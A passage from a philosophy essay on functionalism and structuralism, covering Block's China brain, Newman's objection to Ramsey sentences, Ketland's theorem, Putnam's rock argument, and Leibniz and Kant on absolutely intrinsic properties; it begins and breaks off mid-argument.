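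Lewis then has to say which population is the appropriate one, and whichever he chooses, whether the madman is in pain will depend on other people. If nearly everyone had been wired as he is, his nerve activity would not have been pain, though nothing about him would have been different. The post's title hints at a grimmer version, in which killing everybody else would end his suffering. It is hard to believe that something he feels depends on other people in this way. The madman doesn't mind his state and injury doesn't cause it, so it has little in common with pain as we know it except its place in the brain. A functionalist may therefore do better to deny that he is in pain.

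### The case for relations alone

Unlike behaviourists, functionalists can say that pain makes people wince. They can also explain how super-spartans can feel pain without screaming, because a state can tend to cause screaming even when another state, such as the belief that screaming is shameful, prevents it.

A more ambitious argument appeals to science. It holds that mental states are defined by their causes and effects because psychology, whose job is to discover what mental states are, describes them that way. Block replies that the same reasoning fails in physics. If we replaced the names in current physical theory with variables, he says, nothing would distinguish the variable for "proton" from the variable for "antiproton", yet protons and antiprotons are different things and annihilate each other. He allows that functionalists could answer that mental states, unlike protons, consist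 in their causal relations. But they would then be relying on a special claim about minds rather than a general fact about science.

Pereboom connects relational description with the ideal that objective knowledge is open to any rational observer. A Martian who perceives by radar and has never tasted Coke could check every entry in the drinks machine's table by dropping in coins and recording what comes out. Similarly, a scientist who had never felt pain could investigate which state skin damage causes in us, and what that state causes in turn. If "pain" named a quality that people could know only by feeling it, this scientist could not learn what we meant by the word, and two sufferers could never check that they meant the same thing.

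This is a strong reason to want relational descriptions, but it doesn't prove that they are complete. Kant, as Pereboom presents him, thought that such theories give us sufficient knowledge, but he agreed with Leibniz that they can't describe the whole of a thing. A functionalist who claims to have described pain completely must also assume that any competent observer could in principle find out everything about it. Someone who thinks that pain has a private quality will reject that assumption.

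### What the lookup machine lacks

Block's conversation machine and Jones's Blockhead twin passed every behavioural test. Functionalists can still deny that either machine thinks, because neither has internal states that work together as Jones's do.

Wet streets cause Jones to believe that it is raining, and the belief lasts all morning. It combines with his wish to stay dry to make him take an umbrella, and with his plan to water the garden to make him leave the hose alone. If he remembers an open window, it also makes him start to worry about the carpet. Blockhead would also take the umbrella and leave the hose alone, but it has no single state that contributes to all this, only a place in its table. We could tell Jones and Blockhead apart by damaging them, as with the maze machines.

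However, the result depends on what we count as a state. Suppose we give the drinks machine a third state, S3, which responds to coins as S1 does, and rewire the machine so that a dime moves it from S1 to S3. Customers will notice no difference, but the machine no longer has its original two states unless we count "being in S1 or S3" as one state, in which case it fits the original table. We could similarly group every place in Blockhead's table where Jones would believe that it was raining, and call the group a belief.

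To exclude Blockhead, functionalists must require beliefs and wishes to be distinct states, each able to combine with many others to produce its effects, rather than labels for long lists of entries. Lewis's definitions include this requirement if "state" and "causes" are read strictly, but Putnam's tables of total states do not. The strict reading seems right, since Blockhead lacks such states, but it brings functional specification closer to a description of internal structure.

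### The nation of China

Block argues that functionalists are also too liberal, meaning that they attribute minds to things that lack them. He imagines an artificial body like yours, with radio equipment in place of a brain. The equipment connects its nerves to the people of China, then about a billion. Satellites display a letter for the system's current state, and each citizen is responsible for one square of a machine table that describes you. When the letter is G and a certain input arrives, for example, one citizen sends a particular output and changes the letter to M. None of them needs to understand what the body is doing. For an hour, the whole system has your functional organisation. Functionalism therefore implies that it would feel pain when somebody pinches its arm, which Block doubts.

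Block answers several objections to the set-up. An hour is long enough, because functional organisation depends on what a system *would* do in each state, not on how much it actually does. A flood on the Yangtze might ruin the simulation, but it wouldn't count as an input, just as a bomb in a computer wouldn't. The nation's slowness doesn't matter much either. If we met creatures whose conversation we could follow only in time-lapse films, we wouldn't conclude that they had no minds.

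The kind of functionalism Block is attacking holds that an experience is identical with a state in the table. The nation is in that state, so if there is nothing it is like to be the nation, the state can occur without the experience and the two are not identical. The argument therefore rests on our doubt that the nation feels anything. Block grants that such intuitions are unreliable, and that a lump of grey tissue doesn't look likely to have experiences either. But we know that brains can have experiences, because we have brains and experiences ourselves, and we have no comparable evidence about nations. The body's screams don't provide any, because its designers built it to copy our behaviour.

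A natural explanation of the doubt is that the nation's parts have minds of their own, and Block tests it with another story. You settle in a distant region where tiny people fly tiny spaceships that behave exactly like our elementary particles. As you eat and breathe, these ships gradually replace the matter in your body. Block thinks you would still feel pain, because neither your psychology nor the workings of your nerves would have changed. The nation differs from us in both respects. If those differences are the source of our doubt, then the nation lacks the right internal structure, and the story is, if anything, a reason not to look for what it lacks in what particles are like in themselves.

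Functionalists such as Daniel Dennett reply that Block's example refutes only crude versions of their theory, and that we can't keep in mind everything the nation would have to do to match even a simple experience. They also suspect that our reaction to the example reflects a prejudice against minds that are slow or oddly shaped, and William Lycan suspects a further prejudice against minds whose parts are far apart.

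Sydney Shoemaker argued that a being functionally identical to us but without experience is impossible. Such a being would be as convinced as we are that it was in pain, so if it were possible, our own conviction would be no evidence that we feel anything. Block rejects the argument, and those who side with him can reply that we know our pains by having them rather than by noticing the beliefs they cause.

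Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, denies that functionalists have left feelings out. He argues that pain is a feeling, and that part of its role is to make people judge that they are in pain and recognise it when it returns, so a theory of what pain is must also be a theory of how it feels. This would be a good answer to someone who agreed that Block's nation was in pain but denied that it felt anything. But Block doubts that the nation is in pain at all, and to answer him Lewis would first have to show that playing the role is enough for being in pain.

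The doubt is much weaker for belief. Suppose the citizens copy your table and every process that psychologists would ever find in you, and suppose that remembering something means storing a sentence that expresses it. If one citizen stores the right sentence, there is good reason to say that the system remembers. Block also finds it hard to imagine two people with the same functional organisation, one of whom believes *p* and disbelieves *q* while the other believes *q* and disbelieves *p*, because some situation would surely lead them to act differently. He has no difficulty imagining that grass looks to one person as fire hydrants look to another, though both call grass green and stop at red lights.

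## Whether relations alone pick anything out

Lewis's method replaces the names of mental states with variables and uses relations to specify which states we mean. The British mathematician Max Newman found a problem with descriptions of this kind long before anyone applied them to minds. He was criticising Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), which argued that we know only the structure of the external world.

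### Newman's objection

Russell thought that perception tells us how outside things are arranged but not what they are like in themselves. When we hear notes of different pitch, for instance, we can infer that their causes form a series parallel to pitch, but not what varies along the series. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, compares this knowledge with what we could tell a blind man about a picture.

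Two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that any two members of one are related exactly when their partners in the other are. Suppose four people are each acquainted with exactly two of the others. Four dots around a circle, with lines joining neighbours, have the same structure, even though dots aren't people and being joined by a line isn't acquaintance.

Logicians usually treat a two-place relation as a set of pairs. A spoon, a cat, the Moon and last Tuesday are therefore arranged in a ring by the relation made up of the pairs spoon and cat, cat and Moon, Moon and Tuesday, and Tuesday and spoon. We could do the same with any other four things, and with any other structure that has four members. So if all we know is that *some* relation arranges certain things in a ring of four, we know only that there are four of them. Newman concludes that if Russell were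 right, we could know nothing about the external world except that it exists and, in theory, how many things it contains.

Newman illustrates the point with four items called *a*, α, β and γ, and the illustration adapts easily to pain. Let *a* be pain, and let the Greek letters stand for three of its effects: pulling one's hand away, shouting, and being ready to say that it hurts. In a very small theory of pain, *a* causes each of the three. If we replace both "pain" and "causes" with variables, we get:

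∃*R* ∃*x* (*x* *R* α & *x* *R* β & *x* *R* γ)

Causation makes this true, but so does the relation one thing has to another when we have labelled the first with a Latin letter and the second with a Greek one. (Newman's own relation was "denoted by letters of different alphabets", which, unlike causation, holds in both directions.) Among these four items the two relations have the same extension, meaning they hold between exactly the same pairs. We therefore can't tell from the sentence alone whether pain makes people shout or we have merely given pain a Latin letter and shouting a Greek one.

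### Ketland's theorem

The four-item theory is tiny, but the trouble doesn't go away in larger ones. Ketland (2004), in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, proved a general result about scientific theories. He sorts the relations in a theory Θ into three groups: those among observable things (*O*), those among unobservable things (*T*), and mixed relations that connect the two (*M*). The Ramsey sentence keeps the observable relations and replaces the rest with variables:

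ℜ(Θ) = ∃*Y* ∃*Z* Θ(*O*, *Y*, *Z*)

Call the observable things in the world *A* and the unobservable things *B*. A model of Θ is any collection of things and relations, real or purely mathematical, of which Θ is true. Ketland's theorem is then:

ℜ(Θ) is true if and only if Θ has a full model ((*A*′, *B*′), *O*′, *M*′, *T*′) with (*A*′, *O*′) ≅ (*A*, *O*) and |*B*′| = |*B*|

On the "full" reading, every set of pairs, triples and so on counts as a relation. The Ramsey sentence is then true if and only if the theory has a model whose observable part has the same structure as the observable world, and which has as many unobservable things as there really are.

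One direction of the proof is short. If the Ramsey sentence is true, some relations on the real things satisfy Θ, and the real things with those relations are the model we need. For the other direction, suppose that we have a suitable model. Let φ be the pairing that matches its observable part with the observable world. Since *B*′ and *B* are equally numerous, we can also pair their members one to one, by a mapping ψ. We then carry the model's relations across to the real things:

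*M*\* = {(φ(*x*), ψ(*y*)) : (*x*, *y*) ∈ *M*′}

*T*\* = {(ψ(*y*₁), ψ(*y*₂)) : (*y*₁, *y*₂) ∈ *T*′}

Two real unobservable things stand in *T*\* exactly when their partners in the model stand in *T*′. The real things, with *O*, *M*\* and *T*\*, therefore have the same structure as the model, so Θ is true of them. The Ramsey sentence requires only that some relations make Θ true, so it is true as well.

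In 1985 the philosophers William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman made a slightly stronger claim. They thought the Ramsey sentence of Θ would be true if Θ was consistent, had only true observable consequences, and got the number of things right. Ketland shows that a theory can have only true observable consequences and still lack a model whose observable part matches the world. He agrees, though, that the Ramsey sentence adds little except the number of things to the claim that the theory fits what we observe.

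Suppose we apply the theorem to psychology, treating stimuli and movements as observable and inner states as unobservable. The Ramsey sentence of a psychological theory would then be true of any creature whose behaviour fits the theory and which has the right number of inner states. Functionalism would add nothing to behaviourism except a requirement on the number of inner states. Jones and his Blockhead twin would again have the same mind, provided that Blockhead had enough states.

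Lewis's requirement that only one set of occupants fit the theory would not prevent this, and might make matters worse. If one pairing of *B*′ with *B* carries the relations across, so does a pairing that swaps two of the inner states. Unless those two states have exactly the same place in the theory, the swap produces a second set of relations that fits equally well, so the definitions would name nothing.

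*The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism*, a 2013 post on a mathematical philosophy blog, sets out the argument in four steps. The first is a theorem, and the post treats the other three as conclusions that also depend on definitions. Nobody disputes Ketland's theorem, so the question for functionalists is whether they define mental states in the way it assumes.

### Keeping causation fixed

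Ketland replaced the mixed relations with variables "pending further clarification", and remarks that he had seen no explicit discussion of whether to do so. This choice matters a great deal in psychology. Causation is a mixed relation when skin damage causes pain, but a relation among unobservable states when pain causes worry. The theorem applies only if we replace causation with a variable in both cases.

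Lewis keeps "causes" rather than replacing it with a variable, and he would also keep "because" and "it is a law that". Ketland's proof then fails at the step that copies relations from a model onto the world's objects, because nothing guarantees that the pairs in the resulting sets will be cases of causation.

Lewis's version of functionalism requires more than the right behaviour and enough inner states. In the three-sentence theory of pain, a single state causes both the cry of "ouch" and the worry that wrinkles the brow. A creature could instead have two separate skin sensors, one that triggers the cry directly and one that triggers a relay, which wrinkles the brow. When something damages its skin, the creature cries out and frowns as the theory predicts, and it has enough inner states. But none of them causes both the cry and the state that produces the frown, so Lewis's sentence is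 false of the creature.

Newman foresaw this kind of reply. He accepted that if we directly understand what it is for two events to be causally adjacent, we say something substantial when we describe how that relation structures the unperceived world. Russell's answer was similar. According to Kleiner (2024), in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, Russell held that we are directly acquainted with certain relations in space and time.

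This reply exposes the functionalist to an objection, because it relies on an understanding of causation that goes beyond knowing which things causation connects. Newman warned that if we admit one such piece of knowledge, somebody will ask why we shouldn't admit others. A believer in private qualities could say that we know what pain is like at least as directly as we know what causing is.

Functionalists can answer that causation is public and that they can explain it further. Lewis's *Causation* (1973) starts from two definitions by David Hume. In the first, a cause is followed by its effect, and things similar to the cause are followed by things similar to the effect. In the second, the effect would not have existed without the cause. Either definition would distinguish causation from the alphabet relation. Jones would not have shouted without the pain, but he would have shouted just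 as loudly if we had given the shout a Latin letter.

These definitions also use terms we have to understand, such as "similar" and "would have". Schwarz, in *Causation and the Ramsey-Carnap-Lewis account of theoretical terms*, credits Peter Menzies and Huw Price with noticing that Lewis equates a term's role in a theory with a *causal* role. Defining "cause" by its causal role would be circular. Schwarz regards the equation as a slip, whereas Menzies and Price took it to reveal a severe limit on the method. Schwarz's view seems better, since Lewis elsewhere allows a theory to specify "causal (and other) relations". But if a functionalist defines causation by other relations, those relations must keep their meanings, because Newman's objection returns if we replace every relation with a variable.

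This is a real concession, but it concerns only relations. Someone can know what causation is without knowing what the things it connects are like in themselves.

### Putnam's rock

A critic may say that the creature with two wires does have a state of the required kind, that of having *both* wires live. This state seems to cause the cry and the frown. We can object that the second wire contributes nothing to the cry, but then we are restricting what counts as a state or a cause. Without some such restriction, functional organisation is very easy to find, even if we keep causation fixed.

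Hilary Putnam, who had proposed machine functionalism in the 1960s, used this fact against it in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that every ordinary physical object realizes every finite automaton, which is a machine with a finite table of states like the drinks machine's. The argument is simplest for a machine without inputs.

1. Take a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, changing once a minute.
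2. Watch a rock for four minutes. Its exact physical condition keeps changing, because it exchanges heat and light with its surroundings, so it is in different conditions in each minute. Call these *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and *r*₄.
3. Define A as "*r*₁ or *r*₃", and B as "*r*₂ or *r*₄".
4. The rock has now gone through A, B, A, B.
5. Given the surroundings, the laws of physics ensure that *r*₂ follows *r*₁, and so on. So each state of the rock brings about the next one, as the machine's table requires.

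We could group the rock's conditions differently to make it run through the states of any other machine without inputs. A rock does not respond to coins as a Coke machine does, so the argument needs a change for machines with inputs and outputs. Putnam concluded that any object with the right outward behaviour realizes every automaton with that behaviour, and hence that functionalism, if true, would imply behaviourism. This is the collapse that Ketland's theorem seemed to threaten, but Putnam reached it without replacing causation with a variable. The same worry applies to any attempt to find goals among the many numbers inside a neural network.

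David Chalmers's first reply, in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), is that Putnam matched the machine's table to a single run, but the table also covers what would have happened in other conditions. A machine in state A must go into B even if the room is a little warmer. If the room had been warmer, the rock might never have been in *r*₂, and Putnam's grouping doesn't assign any state to the condition it would have been in instead.

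Chalmers admits that this is not enough. Suppose the rock contains a reliable clock and a dial that keeps whatever setting we give it. We can let each dial setting stand for a different starting state, and map each combination of setting and clock reading to the state the machine would have reached by then. The rock now satisfies the conditionals too, and it realizes every automaton without inputs. For automata with inputs, a full record of the inputs so far, such as Blockhead's place in its table, can play much the same role, as long as the outputs are right.

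His second point is that a table of total states doesn't distinguish the many components of a mind or a computer. Chalmers instead describes the system by a list of substates and requires a separate physical part for each. Each part's next value must depend on the present values of the others as the description specifies, even for combinations that never arise. With a hundred components of two values each, the system must get 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations right, which a clock and a dial don't come close to doing.

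This is a good answer to the argument about the rock, and it also excludes Blockhead, which has one place in a table instead of many interacting parts. Peter Godfrey-Smith later revived the objection in *Triviality Arguments against Functionalism* (2009). He divides a system into its sensors and effectors and everything that controls them. He argues that we could make any sufficiently complex object behave like an intelligent agent by changing only its sensors and effectors. If we may group physical conditions as we like, that object will then count as having the agent's organisation. But new sensors and effectors shouldn't give a thing a mind, so the object must already have had the relevant organisation.

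Godfrey-Smith thinks functionalists can resist this argument if they give up some of the independence from physics they usually claim for functional descriptions. They have to specify which physical conditions may count as one state and which parts of the object may count as components. A functional specification that excludes the rock therefore includes a fair amount about internal structure.

### Natural properties

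The combined wires, the rock's state A and the ring of spoon, cat, Moon and Tuesday all depend on a very generous notion of properties and relations, which Lewis accepted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, he held that for any set of actual or possible things there is a property that all and only those things have, and for any set of ordered pairs there is a relation. But in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) he also argued that some properties are more natural than others. Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness* gives the example of negative charge, which Lewis would count as far more natural than the property of either being negatively charged or belonging to a spoon. If "there is a relation" means "there is a *natural* relation", we can no longer make a Ramsey sentence true by collecting pairs.

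Newman had considered restrictions of this kind. He first allowed Russell to exclude "fictitious" relations, which have no character beyond a list of the pairs they connect. This doesn't exclude the alphabet relation, which is more than a list, so Russell would have to exclude it as trivial and keep only important relations. Newman thought this hopeless because, if we know only which things several relations connect, and they all connect the same things, we have no basis for calling one of them important. Importance would have to be an unanalysable feature of the world, which he considered absurd.

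Lewis held that some properties and relations are more natural than others, which is close to what Newman found absurd. The idea seems less strange than Newman made it sound, since physicists treat charge as a better candidate for a basic property than the property of being either charged or a spoon. Still, Dorr and Hawthorne report that some philosophers regard talk of naturalness as a serious mistake in metaphysics. Kleiner mentions two further objections from the literature, that what scientists count as natural may change and that we may need non-structural language to say which relations are natural.

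Newman also pointed out that even an agreed class of important relations would be useless if every structure could be produced by some member of the class. A class that avoids this problem is probably easier to find for minds than for Russell's unperceived world, because we can open up the creature with two wires, trace them, and find that no single state of an ordinary kind plays the role of pain.

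Functionalists have their own reason to be careful about requiring naturalness. The state that a lever and a capacitor share when each serves as S2 is not very natural. This isn't a problem for Lewis, because he identifies pain with its realizer, and human nerve activity and a Martian's inflated cavities may each be natural enough. Role functionalists identify pain with the shared state, so they can require each realizer to be fairly natural, but they can't require this of pain itself.

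### The limit set by symmetry

Even if we know which relation a description is about, and can tell whether it holds between any two items, the description may not pick out a particular item.

A symmetry, or automorphism, of a structure is a one-to-one mapping of its set of items onto itself that preserves all the relations among them. If a symmetry takes *a* to *b*, then every purely relational description that fits *a* also fits *b*, because the mapping turns each fact about *a*'s relations into a matching fact about *b*'s. The converse holds in a finite structure, so if no symmetry takes *a* to *b*, some relational description fits one and not the other.

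Three nodes can be connected in a loop, with arrows from *a* to *b*, from *b* to *c*, and from *c* back to *a*. Every node then has one arrow coming in and one going out. Longer descriptions, such as "has an arrow to something that has an arrow to something else", also fit all three. We can describe how the arrows connect the three nodes, but we can't single one out from the arrows alone. If we erase the arrow from *c* to *a*, the nodes form a chain and each has its own description, since *a* has no arrow coming in, *c* has none going out, and *b* has one of each.

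| Structure | Symmetries (including leaving everything in place) | Items that the relation singles out |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle with arrows running round it | 3 | None |
| Chain of three with arrows | 1 | All three |
| Chain of three without arrowheads | 2 | The middle one |
| Ring of four acquaintances | 8 | None |
| Pain and its three effects | 6 | Pain |

In the last row, relations to pain can't distinguish pulling one's hand away from shouting. Lewis avoids this problem because he keeps the ordinary words for inputs and outputs. A symmetry is a problem for him only if it rearranges mental states while leaving every input and output in place. Suppose a theory defines each of two mental states only as an effect of skin damage and a cause of a cry. If two nerve states *s* and *t* fit these roles in one order, they also fit them in the other. The theory then has two realizations, so on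 Lewis's account neither state's name refers to anything. Psychologists might find a further cause or effect that distinguishes the states. If there is none, a functional definition has to treat them alike, which is why philosophers argue over whether the colours have a symmetry of this sort.

### Newman's problem in the study of consciousness

Many researchers on consciousness now describe experiences by mathematical structures, such as a space in which similar colours lie close together. On Kleiner's analysis, the claim that experience has a certain structure usually means that the items in the structure are properties of experiences, such as seeing red, and that the relation the structure specifies exists. But the second condition is trivial if any set of pairs counts as a relation, because given enough properties of experience, some relation will always arrange them as the structure requires.

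With human beings, we can partly avoid the problem by pointing. We can tell someone that a line in the diagram stands for how alike two colours look, and they can check this against their own experience. We can't do this with a bat, so Kleiner thinks the problem threatens any theory meant to cover non-human systems. His main example is integrated information theory, which derives a complicated mathematical structure from a description of a system's state and takes it to specify what the system experiences. The theory does not explain what the parts of the structure stand for in experience. If Newman's objection applies, we learn only how many items there are from its structural claim.

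Kleiner's solution, developed with Tim Ludwig, is to require that something in experience correspond to the mathematical relation. This experienced relation must remain whenever a change in experience preserves the mathematical relation, and disappear whenever a change doesn't. An arbitrary set of pairs of tones will usually fail this test, since no experienced relation appears and disappears with it. It wouldn't be enough to require only that some relation be experienced, as when one tone sounds louder than another, because that relation might have nothing to do with the mathematical one. Requiring both to connect the same number of items wouldn't fix this, since sounding louder and sounding similar each connect two tones. When Kleiner extends the idea beyond consciousness, the changes become differences between situations that the laws of nature allow, which makes his test similar to Chalmers's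 demand that we consider what would happen.

Kleiner argues that no experienced relation could pass his test for a structure with only the trivial symmetry, like the chain with arrows, and suggests that we may have to exclude such structures or improve the test. Excluding them would be a serious loss, because three tones in order of loudness form such a structure, and one tone plainly can sound louder than another. But his proof does not seem to establish that these relations fail, because his formal definition tests a change on one related pair at a time. If we first hear the soft tone and the medium one, and then the medium tone and the loud one, the second tone of each pair sounds louder than the first. That change preserves the relation for the pair, although it is not a symmetry of all three tones. Chains may therefore pass the test.

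Kleiner cites William Seager and Godehard Brüntrup, who take Newman's problem to show that consciousness must have intrinsic qualities. Newman's argument alone doesn't show this. Lewis answers it by keeping causation or by limiting himself to natural relations, and Kleiner answers it by requiring relations that we experience. Each answer only adds a condition on which relation holds. Seager and Brüntrup need the further premise that no relation can be real unless the things it connects also have a nature of their own, and to support it they need an argument like Leibniz's.

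## Leibniz's demand for absolutely intrinsic properties

In letters to Burcher de Volder, a professor at Leiden, Leibniz argued that relations need something underlying them. He was arguing against Descartes, who held that matter is nothing but extension in three dimensions, so that geometry can completely describe a stone. Pereboom calls Descartes's theory arguably the first structuralist one, and credits Leibniz with being the first to recognise it as structuralist.

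### The sphere

In a letter of 1699, which Lloyd Strickland translates in *The Shorter Leibniz Texts*, Leibniz says that extension "is resolved into plurality, continuity and co-existence". On this account, a sphere of Descartes's matter is extended because it has many parts, which join without gaps and exist at the same time. Each of these facts concerns how a part stands to other parts. The sphere's size and shape therefore depend on relations among its parts, even though they look intrinsic because a duplicate of the sphere would have them in any surroundings.

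The size and shape of each half of the sphere are not absolutely intrinsic either, because the halves also consist of extension. Their size and shape resolve into relations among quarters, and those of the quarters into relations among eighths. Descartes thought that matter could be divided for ever, so we never reach a part with a character of its own.

Extension is therefore only a comparatively intrinsic property of the sphere, one that reduces to purely extrinsic properties of its parts. Pereboom calls an extrinsic property *purely* extrinsic if it has no intrinsic aspect. Likely examples are being one of several things and being to the left of something. Being wise doesn't qualify, because it involves a certain level of intelligence as well as a comparison with other people.

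Matter as Descartes conceived it has no absolutely intrinsic properties, and Leibniz thought that nothing real could be like this. He argued that continuity must be the continuity of something, as whiteness is spread through milk, and that there can be a number of things only if there are things to count. According to Pereboom, the principle behind this argument is that any substantial thing must have at least one absolutely intrinsic property, which makes it substantial.

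The comparison with counting doesn't quite support the principle, because it shows only that relations need things to relate, not that those things must have a nature apart from their relations.

One way to fill the gap is to say that a substance is something that could exist by itself. *Intellectualism, Relational Properties and the Divine Mind in Kant’s Pre-Critical Philosophy* (Insole, 2011) quotes the young Kant arguing in 1747 that a substance contains the source of all its properties, and so could exist without any connection to others. If a thing could exist alone, it must have some properties when alone, and these can't consist in relations to other things. This gives Leibniz an intrinsic property, but it guarantees an absolutely intrinsic one only for things without parts, because a solitary sphere would still have its extension.

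Leibniz also gave De Volder an argument about change. Descartes's world has no empty space. If its matter is also uniform, then whenever something moves, exactly similar matter takes its place, and nothing distinguishes one moment from the next. Bare extension therefore can't explain even the appearance of motion. This is a good reason to think that the world contains more than geometry. But charges or forces could supply the missing variety, and the argument leaves open whether they are absolutely intrinsic.

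### Two stronger doctrines

Leibniz sometimes says that there are no purely extrinsic denominations, where a "denomination" is roughly a property that we ascribe to something. Bennett (2001), in *Leibniz and Relations*, separates this from Leibniz's doctrine that every truth about how things are related follows from truths about each of them taken alone. For example, Arnold is taller than Danny because of their two heights. If Danny then outgrows Arnold, the relational doctrine requires only Danny to change. The denial of purely extrinsic denominations requires Arnold to change too, because Leibniz thought that every substance reflects whatever happens to every other.

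Leibniz insists that a man in India who becomes a widower when his wife dies in Europe really changes at her death. *Leibniz's Hyper-Reductionism About Extrinsic Denominations* defends a stronger reading, on which the man's being a widower reduces to facts about him alone.

The principle about substantial things implies none of this. Two particles might have inner natures that don't determine how far apart they are. Leibniz could believe that intrinsic facts determine everything because he denied that the most basic substances exist in space or act on one another. Anyone who thinks that brain cells really affect one another can accept the principle but not the rest of his system.

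### From force to monads

Leibniz told De Volder that force, rather than extension, completes our idea of substance. Pereboom uses gravity to show why force looks like a promising candidate for an absolutely intrinsic property. A sphere's pull depends on the pulls of its parts, and theirs on the pulls of their own parts, but at every stage we find force rather than bare relations. So force could be absolutely intrinsic even if matter divides for ever, and the principle doesn't require smallest particles.

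Kant objected that force is itself a relation. He defined attractive force as what causes two points to approach each other, and repulsive force as what causes them to move apart. Leibniz also denied that the forces physicists measure are basic. They vary from moment to moment, and he held that whatever varies must be a modification of something that lasts. He called this lasting thing primitive force and attributed it to simple substances, or monads.

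The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind* explains why Leibniz thought these substances have no parts. A body is an aggregate, like a flock, and an aggregate is only as real as its members. If the members are aggregates too, we never reach anything real. Extended atoms don't solve this problem, because each has a left half and a right half even if nothing can split it. Points don't solve it either, because things without size never add up to a body. Leibniz concluded that bodies result from substances that are not extended.

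Nothing inside such a substance can move. Leibniz thought its perceptions could still change, most of them unconsciously. He took primitive force to be the substance's tendency to pass from one perception to the next according to a law. Perceptions thus supply the absolutely intrinsic properties that Descartes's matter lacked.

The step about aggregates is doubtful. If every part of a body has force, and so does every part of those parts, it isn't clear why the body must derive its reality from something indivisible.

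### Kant's reply

Kant suspected that Leibniz chose perceptions because we can conceive of nothing else that is absolutely intrinsic. Leibniz's correspondence partly supports this, since he told De Volder in 1704 that the source of action in things is intelligible because it resembles perception and appetite in us. But Leibniz also had his argument about things without parts, so his conclusion didn't depend only on what he could conceive.

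Kant's answer is in the "Amphiboly" chapter of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, whose title means a confusion between two uses of a concept. He accuses Leibniz of treating the things we perceive as if pure thought could grasp them. If we merely think of a substance, we have to suppose that it has something inner. But matter is what appears to us in space, where we find only relations such as attraction and repulsion. Kant admits that it is startling to hear of a thing "consisting wholly of relations". He thinks the strangeness goes away once we remember that matter is only an appearance and so doesn't need an inner nature, as things in themselves would. According to Pereboom, Kant therefore keeps Leibniz's principle but restricts it to substantial things that are real independently of any mind.

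*Kant's Alleged Ambiguity Toward Leibniz* (Gutiérrez-García, 2026) argues that Kant was mainly attacking a version of Leibniz popularised by the German philosopher Christian Wolff. Leibniz, like Kant, called material things phenomena, and he accepted that bodies act on one another physically. Kant and Leibniz may therefore have been closer than the *Critique* suggests, differing mostly over whether we can know what lies behind appearances.

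Most people who now say the mind is physical can't use Kant's reply, because they think brains exist whether or not anybody perceives them. If Kant's restricted principle is true, it applies to the matter in brains.

### Whether we could know inner natures

Pereboom discusses an argument for our ignorance that Rae Langton attributed to Kant in *Kantian Humility* (1998):

1. We know about things only through their effects on us.
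2. We know that a thing has a property only if we can deduce this from its effects.
3. We can't deduce a thing's absolutely intrinsic properties from its effects, because different ones could always have been responsible.
4. So we don't know the absolutely intrinsic properties of anything.

The American philosopher James Van Cleve rejects the second step. He argues that by that standard we would know very little, since we can't deduce how physical objects are related from their effects on us either. He suggests a looser test, such as whether we would no longer believe that a thing had a property if it didn't have it. This test may not allow much knowledge of inner natures, because if a different nature would have had the same effects, we would still have believed in the original one.

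So it matters how closely natures and effects are connected. Langton reads the early Kant as holding that God could have given the same substances different powers to affect one another. Insole replies that, for Kant, God chose only whether to create substances and connect them, because a substance's essence already fixes how it would affect others. On Insole's reading, effects can rule out some natures, although different natures might still have the same effects.

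Kant also argued that we have no direct awareness of inner natures. But, as Pereboom points out, Kant himself thought that we can infer an invisible magnetic matter from the movement of iron filings, and we know that water is H₂O without perceiving its molecules. Similarly, we might have reason to believe in an absolutely intrinsic property if a theory that posits it explains things well. Pereboom therefore concludes only that we are ignorant of such properties for now, though perhaps not for ever. The candidates proposed so far include the Aristotelians' formless "prime matter", Locke's perfect solidity and Leibniz's mental properties. None clearly gives the best explanation, and there may be others that nobody has thought of.

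This version is easier to defend, because it doesn't assume that knowledge requires deduction. But it may overstate what we could learn in the future. Chemists could test the hypothesis that water is H₂O because molecules with different structures behave differently. If perfect solidity and prime matter would come with exactly the same forces, it is hard to see how an experiment could favour either.

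### Structure without inner natures

Other philosophers think there is nothing here to be ignorant of. David Armstrong remarked that mass, charge and momentum "show a distressing tendency to dissolve into relations". Structural realists think science is a guide to the structure of the world. John Worrall, who revived the view in 1989, pointed out that Augustin Fresnel's equations for the reflection of light survived in James Clerk Maxwell's later theory, although the elastic ether Fresnel believed in did not. He concluded that we should trust successful theories' descriptions of structure. This view is compatible with hidden natures and close to Kant's position.

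James Ladyman and Steven French go further and hold that structure is all there is. They appeal to quantum physics, in which swapping two electrons doesn't produce a new state, so electrons hardly seem to be separate individuals. If the most basic things exist only as parts of a structure, none of them could exist alone, and the argument from a solitary substance fails. However, the facts about electrons show only that no intrinsic property distinguishes one from another, and electrons might still all have the same intrinsic property.

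A related view is that all basic properties are pure powers. On this view, charge is simply the power to attract and repel, not a quality that gives things that power. A property has a quiddity if something other than its causal role fixes its identity, and Stephen Barker explains in *Dispositional monism, relational constitution and quiddities* that pure powers are supposed to have none. He quotes the philosopher Alexander Bird, for whom a property is entirely "a matter of second-order relations to other properties".

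A world of pure powers might not violate Leibniz's principle. A glass is fragile even in an empty room, and if a particle has its powers in the same way, they may be absolutely intrinsic, as Leibniz thought force might be. But if Bird is right, the identity of each power depends entirely on things outside that power.

### The regress of pure powers

The philosopher E. J. Lowe argued that pure powers could have no definite identity. Suppose that P is the power to produce Q, Q is the power to produce R, and R is the power to produce P. To say what P is, we have to say what Q is, then what R is, and that leads back to P. If the series never returned to P, it would never end. The circle of belief and desire had the same form, and Lewis escaped it by defining all the mental states together. But Lewis's definitions relied on the ordinary words for stimuli and movements, and a world of nothing but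 powers has only other powers to define each power by.

Bird replied that each power gets its identity from its unique position in an asymmetric structure, as Azzano explains in *Individuating Powers*. The loop of P, Q and R is not such a structure, because all three have the same position. Suppose we draw properties as dots and join them with lines that have no arrows. Apart from a single dot, the smallest diagram in which every dot has its own position contains six dots. One example is a triangle with corners A, B and C, with D joined to A, E to B, and F to E.

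| Dot | Description by lines alone |
|---|---|
| A | Three lines, one of them to a dot with no other line |
| B | Three lines, none of them to a dot with no other line |
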